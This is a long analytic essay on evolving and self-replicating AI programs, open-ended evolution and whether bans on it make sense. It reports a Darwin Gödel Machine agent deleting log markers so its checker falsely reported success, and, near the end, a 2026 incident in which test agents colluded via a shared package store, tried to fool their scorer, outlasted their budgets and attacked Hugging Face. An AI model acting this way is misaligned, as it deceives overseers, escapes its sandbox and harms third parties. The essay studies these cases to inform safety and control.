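People wrote the first self-replicating programs in Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs could arise by themselves. They generated 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each, in a programming language where only ten of the 256 byte values were instructions. In each round, software joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite any part of itself, and separated them again. They did not score the strings, add new ones or remove any.

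Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, because many copies of one program compress differently from random bytes. In runs of only 128 rounds, a takeover occurred in 3 of 1,000, so few of the successful self-replicators could have been present at the start. Even a working self-replicator that the researchers inserted by hand took over in only 22% of such short runs, because other programs could overwrite it before it spread.

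Self-replicators took over about as often without mutation as they did at the usual mutation rate of 0.024%. In runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, they took over about half the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Their Google team has since revised part of that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify individual self-replicators, which let them separate the first appearance of one from its later spread. The interacting population produced its first self-replicator after an average of about 5 million program tests. Completely random strings took 29 million tests, but when the researchers made half of the random bytes instructions, they needed only 450,000, and after another small adjustment only 94,000. Interaction was therefore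 not an especially good way to find a self-replicator, but the takeover required it, since a program cannot spread if it never meets another.

The programming language strongly affected whether self-replicators arose. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, the shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which a self-replicator needed only 25 bytes, but none arose even after billions of program runs. When they added one by hand, it often took over.

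A random string has a chance of one in 256²⁵, or about one in 10⁶⁰, of matching a particular 25-byte program. Many different programs might work, so the real odds are better, but they still fall quickly as the shortest working program gets longer. An AI model of several gigabytes will not arise from random bytes, because people will train it, and its ability to copy itself will come from that training and the tools they give it. *Computational Life* is more informative about what can happen once programs can copy themselves, since programs without any goal took over their simulated world by overwriting others with copies of themselves.

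Self-replicating programs also became better at copying. In one experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated a grid of 16-byte programs running on the Z80, a real processor. Several early forms of self-replicator coexisted, and then others replaced them by using the processor's built-in command for copying a block of memory. But the simulation was more forgiving than a real computer, because it redirected reads and writes outside a program's small memory to addresses inside it.

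### Warriors rewritten by a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model in place of random mutation to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. Ray had used Core War's language as an example of a language that is larger than it looks. Some versions have only ten basic commands, but combining them with numbers and options gives about 10¹¹ possible instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra.

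Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a short manual for this language and told it to change existing warriors in ways that might improve them. Their software tested the changed warriors and saved the best of each type, defined by how much memory a warrior used and how many processes it started. A warrior earned points by surviving, and earned them faster as its opponents crashed.

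In the first experiment, the software evolved a warrior against each of 294 opponents written by people. The model's unaided attempts had beaten an average of 1.7% of these opponents. After 1,000 steps of evolution per opponent, the evolved warriors together beat or tied with 96.3%, but the average warrior did so against only 27.9%. Most were specialists adapted to a single opponent.

The second experiment had 96 runs of many rounds each. In the full version, a new warrior had to do well against the champions of all earlier rounds. The champions gradually improved against 317 human-written warriors used as an independent test. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained as varied as before. Unrelated animals have likewise evolved similar traits, such as eyes or wings.

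Progress slowed in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opponents that the next warrior faced. They consider the tendency to converge weak, since it appeared only when they combined many runs.

These experiments measured inheritance and selection directly. GPT-4.1 mini made each variant from an existing warrior, and the software recorded how well the variant did. The warriors' code evolved, but the model stayed the same. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory during a battle, but this doesn't give them descendants in the next round, because the researchers' software selects which warriors to save and alter. *Digital Red Queen* therefore belongs to the breeder scenario, even though its programs fight one another. The warriors also cannot run outside the simulator.

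In the experiment, a language model supplied working changes in a difficult programming language, which gives some support to the idea that language models could help malware evolve. Earlier researchers had evolved warriors without language models, but most of their methods worked well only in small versions of the game. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that a model's knowledge can speed up this kind of search by orders of magnitude.

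### Agents that pay for their own computing

Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed Spore.fun as a competition in which AI agents would survive and reproduce by attracting money on the open internet, rather than in a simulator. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that the rules let an agent have two "children" once its cryptocurrency token reached a valuation of $500,000, counting all the tokens that could ever exist. People who owned the parent's tokens voted on the children's traits and purpose. Unsuccessful agents were supposed to disappear.

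The agents could also pay for the computing they needed. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) explains that some services sell access to open AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Networks such as Phala let agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from interfering. With its own wallet and social media account, an agent can in principle earn money, buy more computing and keep running after the person who started it loses interest.

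*Conversable Complexity* (2026) attributes the selection pressure on Spore.fun's agents to markets, online attention, and interaction with people and other agents. No researcher wrote a test to decide which agents should succeed. This resembles the ecosystem scenario more than *Digital Red Queen* does. But people still bought the tokens and voted on what the next agents would be like, so Spore.fun also had many breeders.

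Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong presented a case study of Spore.fun at the 2025 Conference on Artificial Life. The study's title, as listed in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), describes Spore.fun as an "open-environment evolution experiment". The platform's rules allow evolution, since successful agents have children, but they equally allow a speculative market in which people give each new agent a different personality.

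Selection in the sense of the Price equation requires heritable traits to vary together with the number of children agents have. On Spore.fun, an agent might reach the threshold for reproducing because of a joke it posted, or because a rich trader bought its token on a whim. If its children resembled it, that might be because voters liked the same joke. An observer could separate these possibilities by recording each agent's instructions, parent, earnings and number of children, then giving the successful agents' traits to other agents to see whether they also succeed.

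The number of generations was also small. A 2024 diagram in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* shows three. If each agent has two children, three generations starting from one founder contain at most seven agents, and luck can easily outweigh selection in a group that small. In Tierra, by contrast, the software recorded the parent of each new type that reproduced successfully, and Ray could place a parasite with different hosts to see whether it would spread.

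The stronger claims about Spore.fun go well beyond this evidence. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* suggests that such agents could "in theory" evolve ideas faster than people can. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* calls Spore.fun a live system of evolving agents and says that, with this kind of technology, no human can reach in and stop them. It is more plausible that no one can reach into an agent's private memory than that no one can stop the whole system. People can stop buying an agent's tokens, block its social media account or switch off the machines, although they may have trouble coordinating if no single company runs everything. Tong also came from a network that supplies this type of computing, so publicity for Spore.fun was good for the network's business.

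An earlier project was described in evolutionary terms that went beyond its results. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a blockchain program meant to earn its own living and to live "for itself, not as a tool for humans". Its developers ran it in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no real value, and reported that it worked well. The test showed that the mechanism ran, but not whether such programs could make a living from real customers or whether better earners would spread.

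### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The programs in these experiments are far smaller than the most capable AI models. Tierra's first program had 80 instructions of five bits each, or 50 bytes. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each is 40 billion times as large. Tierra's memory held about 375 copies of the first program when full, and Ray's laptop could run such a population for about 40 generations in an hour. To run 375 separate copies of the trillion-weight model, an operator would need 7,500 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights.

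This is a good reason to doubt that whole frontier models will soon evolve as Tierra's programs did. The reason is weaker for agents whose notes evolve, because many of them can share one copy of the weights, but their generations would probably still be much longer than Tierra's.

Ray and his successors also designed their worlds to make evolution easy. Tierra's small instruction set made it more likely that a mutant would still run, and programs found one another's code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Copying required only memory and processor time, which the system gave to every program. An AI agent on the internet has to get past passwords, pay bills and avoid people who want to remove it. But it may start with the ability to write programs and persuade people, while Tierra's first program could only copy itself.

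Adaptation often slowed even in these favourable worlds. In *Digital Red Queen*, the warriors changed less in later rounds. In one version of *Computational Life*, the self-replicators continued to change but remained broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed at all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited. Their own experiments, like Ray's, took place in closed worlds that offered few new ways to survive and replicate. An open environment might keep evolution going for longer, which was part of the appeal of Spore.fun, but its three generations are far too few to tell.

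However, a population can become harder to control without long-lasting progress. Ofria's programs needed only to behave differently on certain inputs, and then to perform a task less regularly, neither of which required a new form of intelligence. AI agents can already do both, so selection might only have to make an existing behaviour more common. That could take a few dozen generations, whereas Boudry thinks a desire for dominance would take thousands or millions to evolve.

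Ofria's last method is also harder to apply outside the laboratory. He could measure how fast every program copied itself and immediately delete any that copied too fast. A company could do something similar if all its agents ran on its own machines and it kept records of their descent, but not if strangers had copied the agents to their own computers.

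## Open-ended evolution and bounded evolutionary search

Parasites appeared in Tierra in less than an hour, but every run eventually reached a point where only details irrelevant to fitness still changed. Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for about four billion years. Artificial life researchers call evolution that keeps doing this "open-ended". Claim 4 of the evolution criterion would make open-ended evolution the target of a ban, but the researchers disagree about what the term covers.

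### Definitions from artificial life

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, a 2024 paper, traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work in the 1990s by Ray and by a researcher named Lindgren. The fullest attempt to pin it down came from a workshop in York in 2015. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on the workshop, loosely define an open-ended system as one that can produce a continual stream of new organisms without settling into a state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. The participants had different things in mind, so the report lists several hallmarks:

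- new adaptations keep appearing;
- new kinds of entity keep appearing;
- individuals keep joining into larger individuals that reproduce as wholes, as single cells once did to form bodies;
- the ability to evolve keeps evolving;
- the entities, or the interactions among them, keep getting more complex.

Open-ended evolution has to be ongoing. Taylor and colleagues write that neither a single new adaptation nor a single increase in complexity is enough.

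Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, shortened the list and specified that new kinds of entities must be "interesting", a word they admit is vague and subjective. They needed a qualifier like this because endless novelty is easy to produce. They describe a program whose products are always different but statistically much the same. Taylor and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which strings of ones and zeros evolve under a rule that favours longer strings. A string of 1,001 digits beats one of 1,000, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. Each longer string is a new adaptation, but it's hard to see how it could be dangerous.

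Open-endedness doesn't require Darwinian evolution either. Packard and colleagues give the example of novelty search, which generates new results without any evident pressure to adapt. A ban on open-ended evolution might therefore miss software that is open-ended in some other way.

### Hughes's observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace "interesting" with something more exact. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or programs, and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item produced at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

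- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A series is novel if, however much of it the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. It is learnable if seeing more of it always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the observer keeps being surprised but can't use the old channels to predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

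By this definition, a system can be open-ended for only some observers, and for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended for human players. People can learn from its games, but further training produces versions that beat even people who have learned from earlier versions. Another system, AdA, learned to solve an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

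Unlike Taylor and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues don't require a population, inheritance or selection. They want to know whether a system can keep making discoveries, which is a reasonable aim for AI researchers but makes their definition a poor basis for a ban. AlphaGo would qualify, although it only plays Go. If the observer is human, a law that used the definition would also stop applying to a system once people could no longer understand its products, because the products would no longer be learnable. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a system might be unsafe.

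### Bedau's activity statistics

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a way to measure open-ended evolution. They reasoned that a useful adaptation should last, so they gave each component of an evolving system a counter that rises as long as the component persists.

Suppose the email shop applies this method to its agents' notes. Each note's counter goes up by one each week that at least one agent has it. Some useless notes will last for a while by luck. To find out how long, the shop simulates a "shadow" population with the same number of copies and shutdowns each week, but chooses at random which agents to copy and shut down. If notes in the shadow population almost never last more than ten weeks, a note that lasts longer in the real population has probably benefited from selection.

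If the shop keeps the same 20 notes forever, the sum of the counters rises by 20 every week, but no new notes pass the ten-week mark. If it replaces all its notes with random ones each week, the notes are always new, but none lasts long enough to pass the mark. Evolution looks open-ended on this measure if new notes keep passing the mark and the number of different notes in use keeps growing.

Bedau and his colleagues applied the statistics to the fossil record, using families of organisms as the components, and classified life on Earth as open-ended. They left out the shadow population because they thought a family's appearance in the fossil record was already good evidence of its adaptive success. A system similar to Tierra failed the test because the diversity of its components stopped growing. The first artificial system to pass was Geb, a simulated world built by the computer scientist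 Alastair Channon, but Channon found it increasingly hard to see what behaviours were evolving in it. An inspector could likewise learn from these statistics that an AI population was still adapting without learning what it was adapting to do.

The inspector would also have to decide in advance what to count. If the shop counts notes, it might miss agents that have begun to work in teams and get copied together. Packard and colleagues discuss avoiding this problem by letting a learning algorithm detect new structures after they appear. The MODES tools separately estimate a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still found no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution.

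Even a perfect measure couldn't prove that novelty will continue, because every record is finite. Suppose one shop thinks of a new note every week and will never run out. Another picks a note at random each week from a stock of 10,000, sometimes repeating itself. The expected number of different notes that the second shop has used after t weeks is

10,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^t)

After 100 weeks, the second shop will have an average of 99.5 different notes, compared with 100 for the first. There is a 61% chance that the second shop won't have repeated a note, in which case an inspector couldn't tell the two shops apart by their records. But the second shop can never have more than 10,000 different notes, while the first will eventually have a million.

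Longer records and statistics help determine whether evolution is open-ended. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, the bacteria's fitness has continued to rise along a curve that has no upper limit. Taylor and colleagues consider a good fit to such a curve a good indication that a system is unbounded. But the curve describes only the generations observed so far, and extending it into the future is extrapolation. Taylor and colleagues also discuss David Ackley's suggestion of testing whether a system that reaches a limit can go further with more memory or a larger population. This would distinguish too few resources from an inability to produce anything new, but researchers can add memory only a finite number of times.

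### Four properties, and the one that carries the danger

People who worry about open-ended evolution often mean more than unlimited novelty. They may also mean that nobody has set the system a goal, that it controls its own reproduction, or that it is in contact with an open environment such as the internet. These properties can occur separately.

| Example | Novelty | Goal | Who or what controls the copying | Where it runs |
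|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit strings selected for length | Unlimited, given enough memory | Set by people | People, through their software | Closed computer |
| AlphaGo | Long-lasting for human players | Set by people | People, through their software | Closed computer |
| Tierra | Ran out | None | The programs, within the simulation | Closed simulation |
| Email shop | Small so far | Set by managers | Managers | Contact with customers |
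| Agents spreading without permission | Could be small | Possibly none | The agents | Open internet |

Unlimited novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. The digit strings have it but are harmless, and neither the hidden copies in the security sweeps nor the programs that got past Ofria's tests needed it.

Lacking a goal isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. Tierra's programs have no goal and can't do anything outside their simulation. A system with a goal can still be dangerous, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing one that people had given them. Without a goal, selection favours whatever spreads, but people who still control the copying can impose a goal later or stop the process.

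Control of copying matters most to the evolutionary argument. As long as people control copying, they can end any lineage they find dangerous, provided they notice in time. Once they lose control, incomplete attempts to remove the copies may select for those that resist removal. An open environment makes this loss serious because it gives the copies more computers to spread to and more people to harm. The danger of uncontrolled evolution therefore comes mainly from copying that people can't stop, combined with contact with the outside world, though it also requires a little heritable variation.

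People may also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when the companies Hendrycks describes can't afford to shut down their agents, or when strangers copy an open model. A better test is therefore whether anyone can and probably would stop the copying, rather than whether the system has taken control of it.

A closed system might also become an open one, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. A system is closed only if the programs inside can't get out, and security that easily contains Tierra's programs may not contain an agent that can find security flaws. So researchers who evolve more capable agents need stronger containment, even if they use the same method of evolution.

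### Promptbreeder, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Bounded evolutionary search is variation and selection that people run inside a closed system to meet a goal they have set. Three well-known examples use a language model to generate the variants.

| System | What varies | What the software keeps | What decides the score | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Instructions given to a language model | Prompts that win comparisons | Questions with known answers | Researchers' computers |
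| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | High-scoring and varied programs | A scoring program that the user supplies | Google's computers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent | Every agent that still runs and can edit code | Coding tests that researchers chose | Isolated environments with time limits |

Google DeepMind researchers introduced Promptbreeder in 2023. It starts with a population of prompts, the instructions that come before a question. The software picks two, tests them on a batch of questions, and replaces the worse one with an altered version of the better one. A language model makes the alteration by following another instruction, called a mutation prompt. The system can also alter the mutation prompts, so its way of producing variation evolves too. The model's weights never change. Hughes and colleagues cite Promptbreeder among several methods that produce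 far better prompts than people write.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves computer programs. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models read earlier attempts and propose edits. The software runs each edited program, scores it, and saves the best in a database from which it chooses future parents. Google DeepMind reported that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of Gemini's training, cutting the total training time by about 1%. The search stayed inside the system, but people took its results out and used them. An agent with its own aims and tools would be much harder to check than a faster multiplication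 method, which a reviewer can go through line by line.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the two sides discussed in their exchange over the ecosystem scenario, takes its name partly from a theoretical machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. His machine would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change instead. Their system works as follows:

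1. It starts with an archive that contains one coding agent, a program through which a language model reads, writes and runs code.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement, and makes the change in its own code.
4. The software tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

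The language model stays fixed, so only the program around it evolves. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, including low-scoring ones. This matters because a change that lowers the score can be a step towards a better design. The lineage that led to the best agent in one run included two drops in score.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents invented better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. In a version where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. A version without the archive also did worse, because one bad change could hold back everything that followed.

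The improvements also worked with models not used in the search, so an evolved lineage of agent code can continue after its original model is replaced. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Some of the gain in scores was luck, however, because choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky agents as well as good ones. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both.

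The system also cheated on one of its tests. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from hallucinating tool use, that is, claiming to have used tools that they hadn't. Their software checked for this by looking for markers that real tool use left in the logs. One agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker reported a success that hadn't occurred. The agent had changed the evidence instead of its behaviour, much as GenProg's program had deleted the files of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues could discover this because they kept every version of the code and a record of its parentage.

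The full title of their paper calls this "open-ended evolution", but 80 agents are far too few to establish that novelty will continue. The researchers leave open whether longer runs would bring further gains, and suggest that a truly open-ended process would also have to change its own tasks. People chose the tests, wrote the rule for picking parents, and owned the machines. The agents rewrote their own code but couldn't alter that rule or the archive, so this was bounded search by the definitions above.

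### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have changed how parents are chosen, when agents change and how much they can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can become a parent again because its descendants have done well. This brings the search closer to selecting for the ability to evolve, one of the hallmarks on the York list.

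Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, without waiting for a separate round of evolution. As with Continual Harness, the changes become heritable only if someone starts new agents from them. But changing tools mid-task also gives people less time to inspect a change before the agent uses it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that organises the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, and the earlier Gödel Agent let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The paper calls such systems "fully open-ended". They remove one restriction, but an agent that can edit its method of improvement may still run out of useful changes, and may still depend on people for its tests, processing power and permission to run.

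So the successors have changed most in producing more novelty and relying less on human design. Neither change alone lets an agent control its own copying or access the internet. But both make it harder to predict what an agent would do with such control if someone later gave it a wallet and a server, as Spore.fun's developers did with their agents.

### Whether progress needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that no AI system could become superhuman across a wide range of tasks without being open-ended. A superhuman system would have to make discoveries that people hadn't made. A model trained on a fixed collection of data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned everything in it. They think that training on ever larger collections would soon bring diminishing returns, and that people rarely record how they arrive at discoveries. An AI system would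 need to propose ideas, test them, and use the results to choose its next experiments, as scientists do.

They suggest four overlapping ways to build one: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions; self-improving systems; software that keeps inventing suitable tasks; and evolutionary search. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, but this doesn't refute the claim about fixed data, because developers have also relied much more on reinforcement learning.

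Hughes and colleagues make a good case for continuing novelty, but their argument doesn't show that AI systems need to control their own reproduction or run without supervision. Science produces new knowledge even though funders, universities and regulators decide which experiments go ahead. Hughes and colleagues also write that people should not try to build open-ended systems unless they can understand and guide them, though they regard steering such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

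Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended search is difficult to steer. In ordinary machine learning, a developer who wants an accurate system rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the developer sets up conditions that might lead to something useful, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a product. The resulting agents may also have their own aims. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people with sexual desire, who later invented birth control.

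Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this gap is always bad. They argue that much of what people value, such as art and justice, depends on our ability to pursue ends other than reproduction. But an AI system that departed from its developers' incentives might not choose ends that people like. Human interventions in nature have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations by controlling every mating. But the cane toads introduced to Australia, which nobody controlled after their release, did great ecological damage and failed to solve the problem they were meant to address.

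In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, and expected the near-term risk to come from agents trained in simulation and then moved to reality. They were thinking partly of physical robots, which are slow and costly to test. Cost is a weaker safeguard now because software agents don't need bodies, and Spore.fun's agents have already tried to earn enough to support themselves on the open internet.

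*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended AI carries different risks from AI built for fixed tasks. It calls for oversight by people and software, repeated safety evaluations, and guidelines that change along with the system. Repeated evaluation makes sense for a changing system because a safety certificate issued in January may not apply to the agents running in June. Changing the guidelines is riskier. If the email shop relaxed a rule whenever its best agents broke it, the agents would in effect be writing the rules. People would need to approve each change for reasons other than the agents' success.

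Both camps want research on control to accompany research on open-endedness, so they disagree less about safety than the titles of their papers suggest. It is harder to decide what to do if a system becomes useful before anyone knows how to steer it. Hughes and colleagues expect open-ended systems to help society respond to new dangers, while *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues that developers should deal with the dangers first. A closed environment partly serves both aims, because researchers can study what such a system discovers without letting it control where its copies run.

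### Two errors a ban could make

A ban on open-ended evolution could prohibit research that poses little danger. It would cover Tierra and Avida, which were attempts to understand how evolution keeps producing new things. It would also cover the Darwin Gödel Machine if regulators took the phrase "open-ended evolution" in the paper's title at face value. Finally, it would stop the experiments that Ecoffet and colleagues propose for finding out whether open-ended systems can be controlled. In one of these, researchers would run a system for a while, continue it in several separate copies, and measure how far the results diverge. A safety law would have little reason to forbid this in a sealed simulation.

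The ban could also miss a dangerous lineage that adapts only a little. If the hidden copies in the security sweeps stopped changing once they had taken over, nothing on the York list would continue to happen, so this wouldn't be open-ended evolution. But the copies would still be running, and the software still couldn't find them.

A stricter definition makes the second error more likely. If regulators wait for evidence that new adaptations have kept appearing for a thousand generations, they will leave most laboratory experiments alone, but they will also miss the hidden copies, which needed only one adaptation. Counting any inherited improvement as open-ended will catch the hidden copies, but also Promptbreeder, AlphaEvolve and the email shop's ordinary business.

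## Whether copying without evolution can be dangerous

The hidden copies in the security sweeps needed only one adaptation to outlast the software searching for them. Other programs have spread across the internet and done serious damage without adapting. These programs count against claim 1 of the evolution criterion, that AI replication is dangerous only with heritable variation and selection.

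### Two worms with fixed code

A worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released one onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the worm spread to thousands of them and disrupted normal work for many days, although it could infect only certain Sun and VAX machines.

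Morris said he wanted to measure the size of the network. His program checked whether a machine already had a copy but, according to Radware's *Morris Worm*, infected it again one time in seven anyway. Copies piled up until some machines could do nothing but run them. *The internet worm*, an analysis of the program's code, found no damage to files. The harm came from the number of copies and the work of removing them. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* cites court documents that put the clean-up cost at $200 to $53,000 per site.

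SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, was much faster. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm slowed as it clogged the networks it used, but it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines and led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections.

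Slammer was only 376 bytes long and had no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Each copy picked its targets with a random-number generator, and because of programming mistakes, the generator's starting value limited which addresses the copy could ever reach. Some copies could therefore reach more machines than others, and later copies had to compete with earlier ones for bandwidth. But each copy took its starting value from the clock of the machine it was on, not from its parent, so the variation wasn't heritable and Slammer didn't evolve.

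The Slammer worm seems to count against claim 1 even though it wasn't an AI system. Slammer could do only one thing, and it would be strange if giving a program more abilities made its copies less dangerous.

### Identical copies with a shared goal

If a criminal tells an agent to empty bank accounts, and the agent makes 1,000 exact copies of itself, instructions included, all 1,000 will try to empty bank accounts. Exact copying preserves whatever made the first agent harmful. If the copies varied, selection might even favour those that spent less time on theft and more on making further copies.

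Exact copies may also cooperate well. In the rule for kin selection, r × b > c, exact copies have a relatedness (r) of 1, so selection would favour any help that benefits the recipient (b) more than it costs the helper (c). But even without a history of selection, two copies that share a goal, such as emptying a particular account, each have a reason to help the other, just as two strangers might campaign together for the same candidate.

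Agents with identical weights and instructions can still lack a common goal, depending on how the goal is worded. They have one if they are all trying to empty the accounts, but not if each is trying to get the highest score for itself. In the email shop, two identical agents might hide useful notes from each other if the managers kept only the one that cleared more emails.

Heritable variation can also undermine cooperation, as it did in Tierra and does in cancer. A population of exact copies can't produce a cheating variant, so it may cooperate more reliably than an evolving one.

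### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left a detailed record of what many copies of one model did when they found a way to communicate. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

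Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one tended to look for ways to cheat. Several of these agents noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one left a request for help there. Others found it and replied, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained this way, so they began looking for a way to fool the scorer.

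On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it discovered how to make one of the company's servers reveal private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Most were looking for information about the scorer.

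About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Most of the agents therefore had the same weights, but their tasks differed, and helping the group often did nothing for an agent's own score. Yet Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Some agents agreed to disable the software they were meant to break into, to test whether a modified version would replace it. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail their own tasks. Others, near the end of their budgets, set up alarms to send information about the scorer to the board after they had stopped running. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newly launched agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that new agent later directed hundreds of others.

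The agents didn't always coordinate well. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Some agreed to sacrifice their own tasks only after others pressured them. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone.

The agents also tended to make the same choices. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, though many recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Similar circumstances had also led the agents to the board. OpenAI reports that 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. These unsolved tasks thus exposed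 the same fault in many copies at once.

These figures do not show how likely agents are to cooperate like this in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and Wijk and colleagues studied only those that reached the board. The researchers also had AI agents read most of the transcripts, and found that these agents made mistakes.

### Whether anything evolved

The agents themselves show no sign of having evolved. OpenAI's researchers launched them in large batches, and nothing in either report suggests that the more successful ones left more copies. Keeping only the highest-scoring agents would have eliminated many of those that gave up their own tasks to help the group.

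The customs of the message board are a better candidate. By the evening of 9 July, the main list had become so long that an agent created a separate mailbox for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and this time a few others replied. Later an agent explicitly copied the pattern from someone else's mailbox because it expected a shorter list to be easier to read. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

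The spread of mailboxes among the agents resembles cultural evolution, in which people copy useful customs and occasionally improve them. But the agents could see for themselves why a mailbox would help, and several may have invented it independently. The mailboxes made the board easier to use, but they don't explain why agents attacked Hugging Face.

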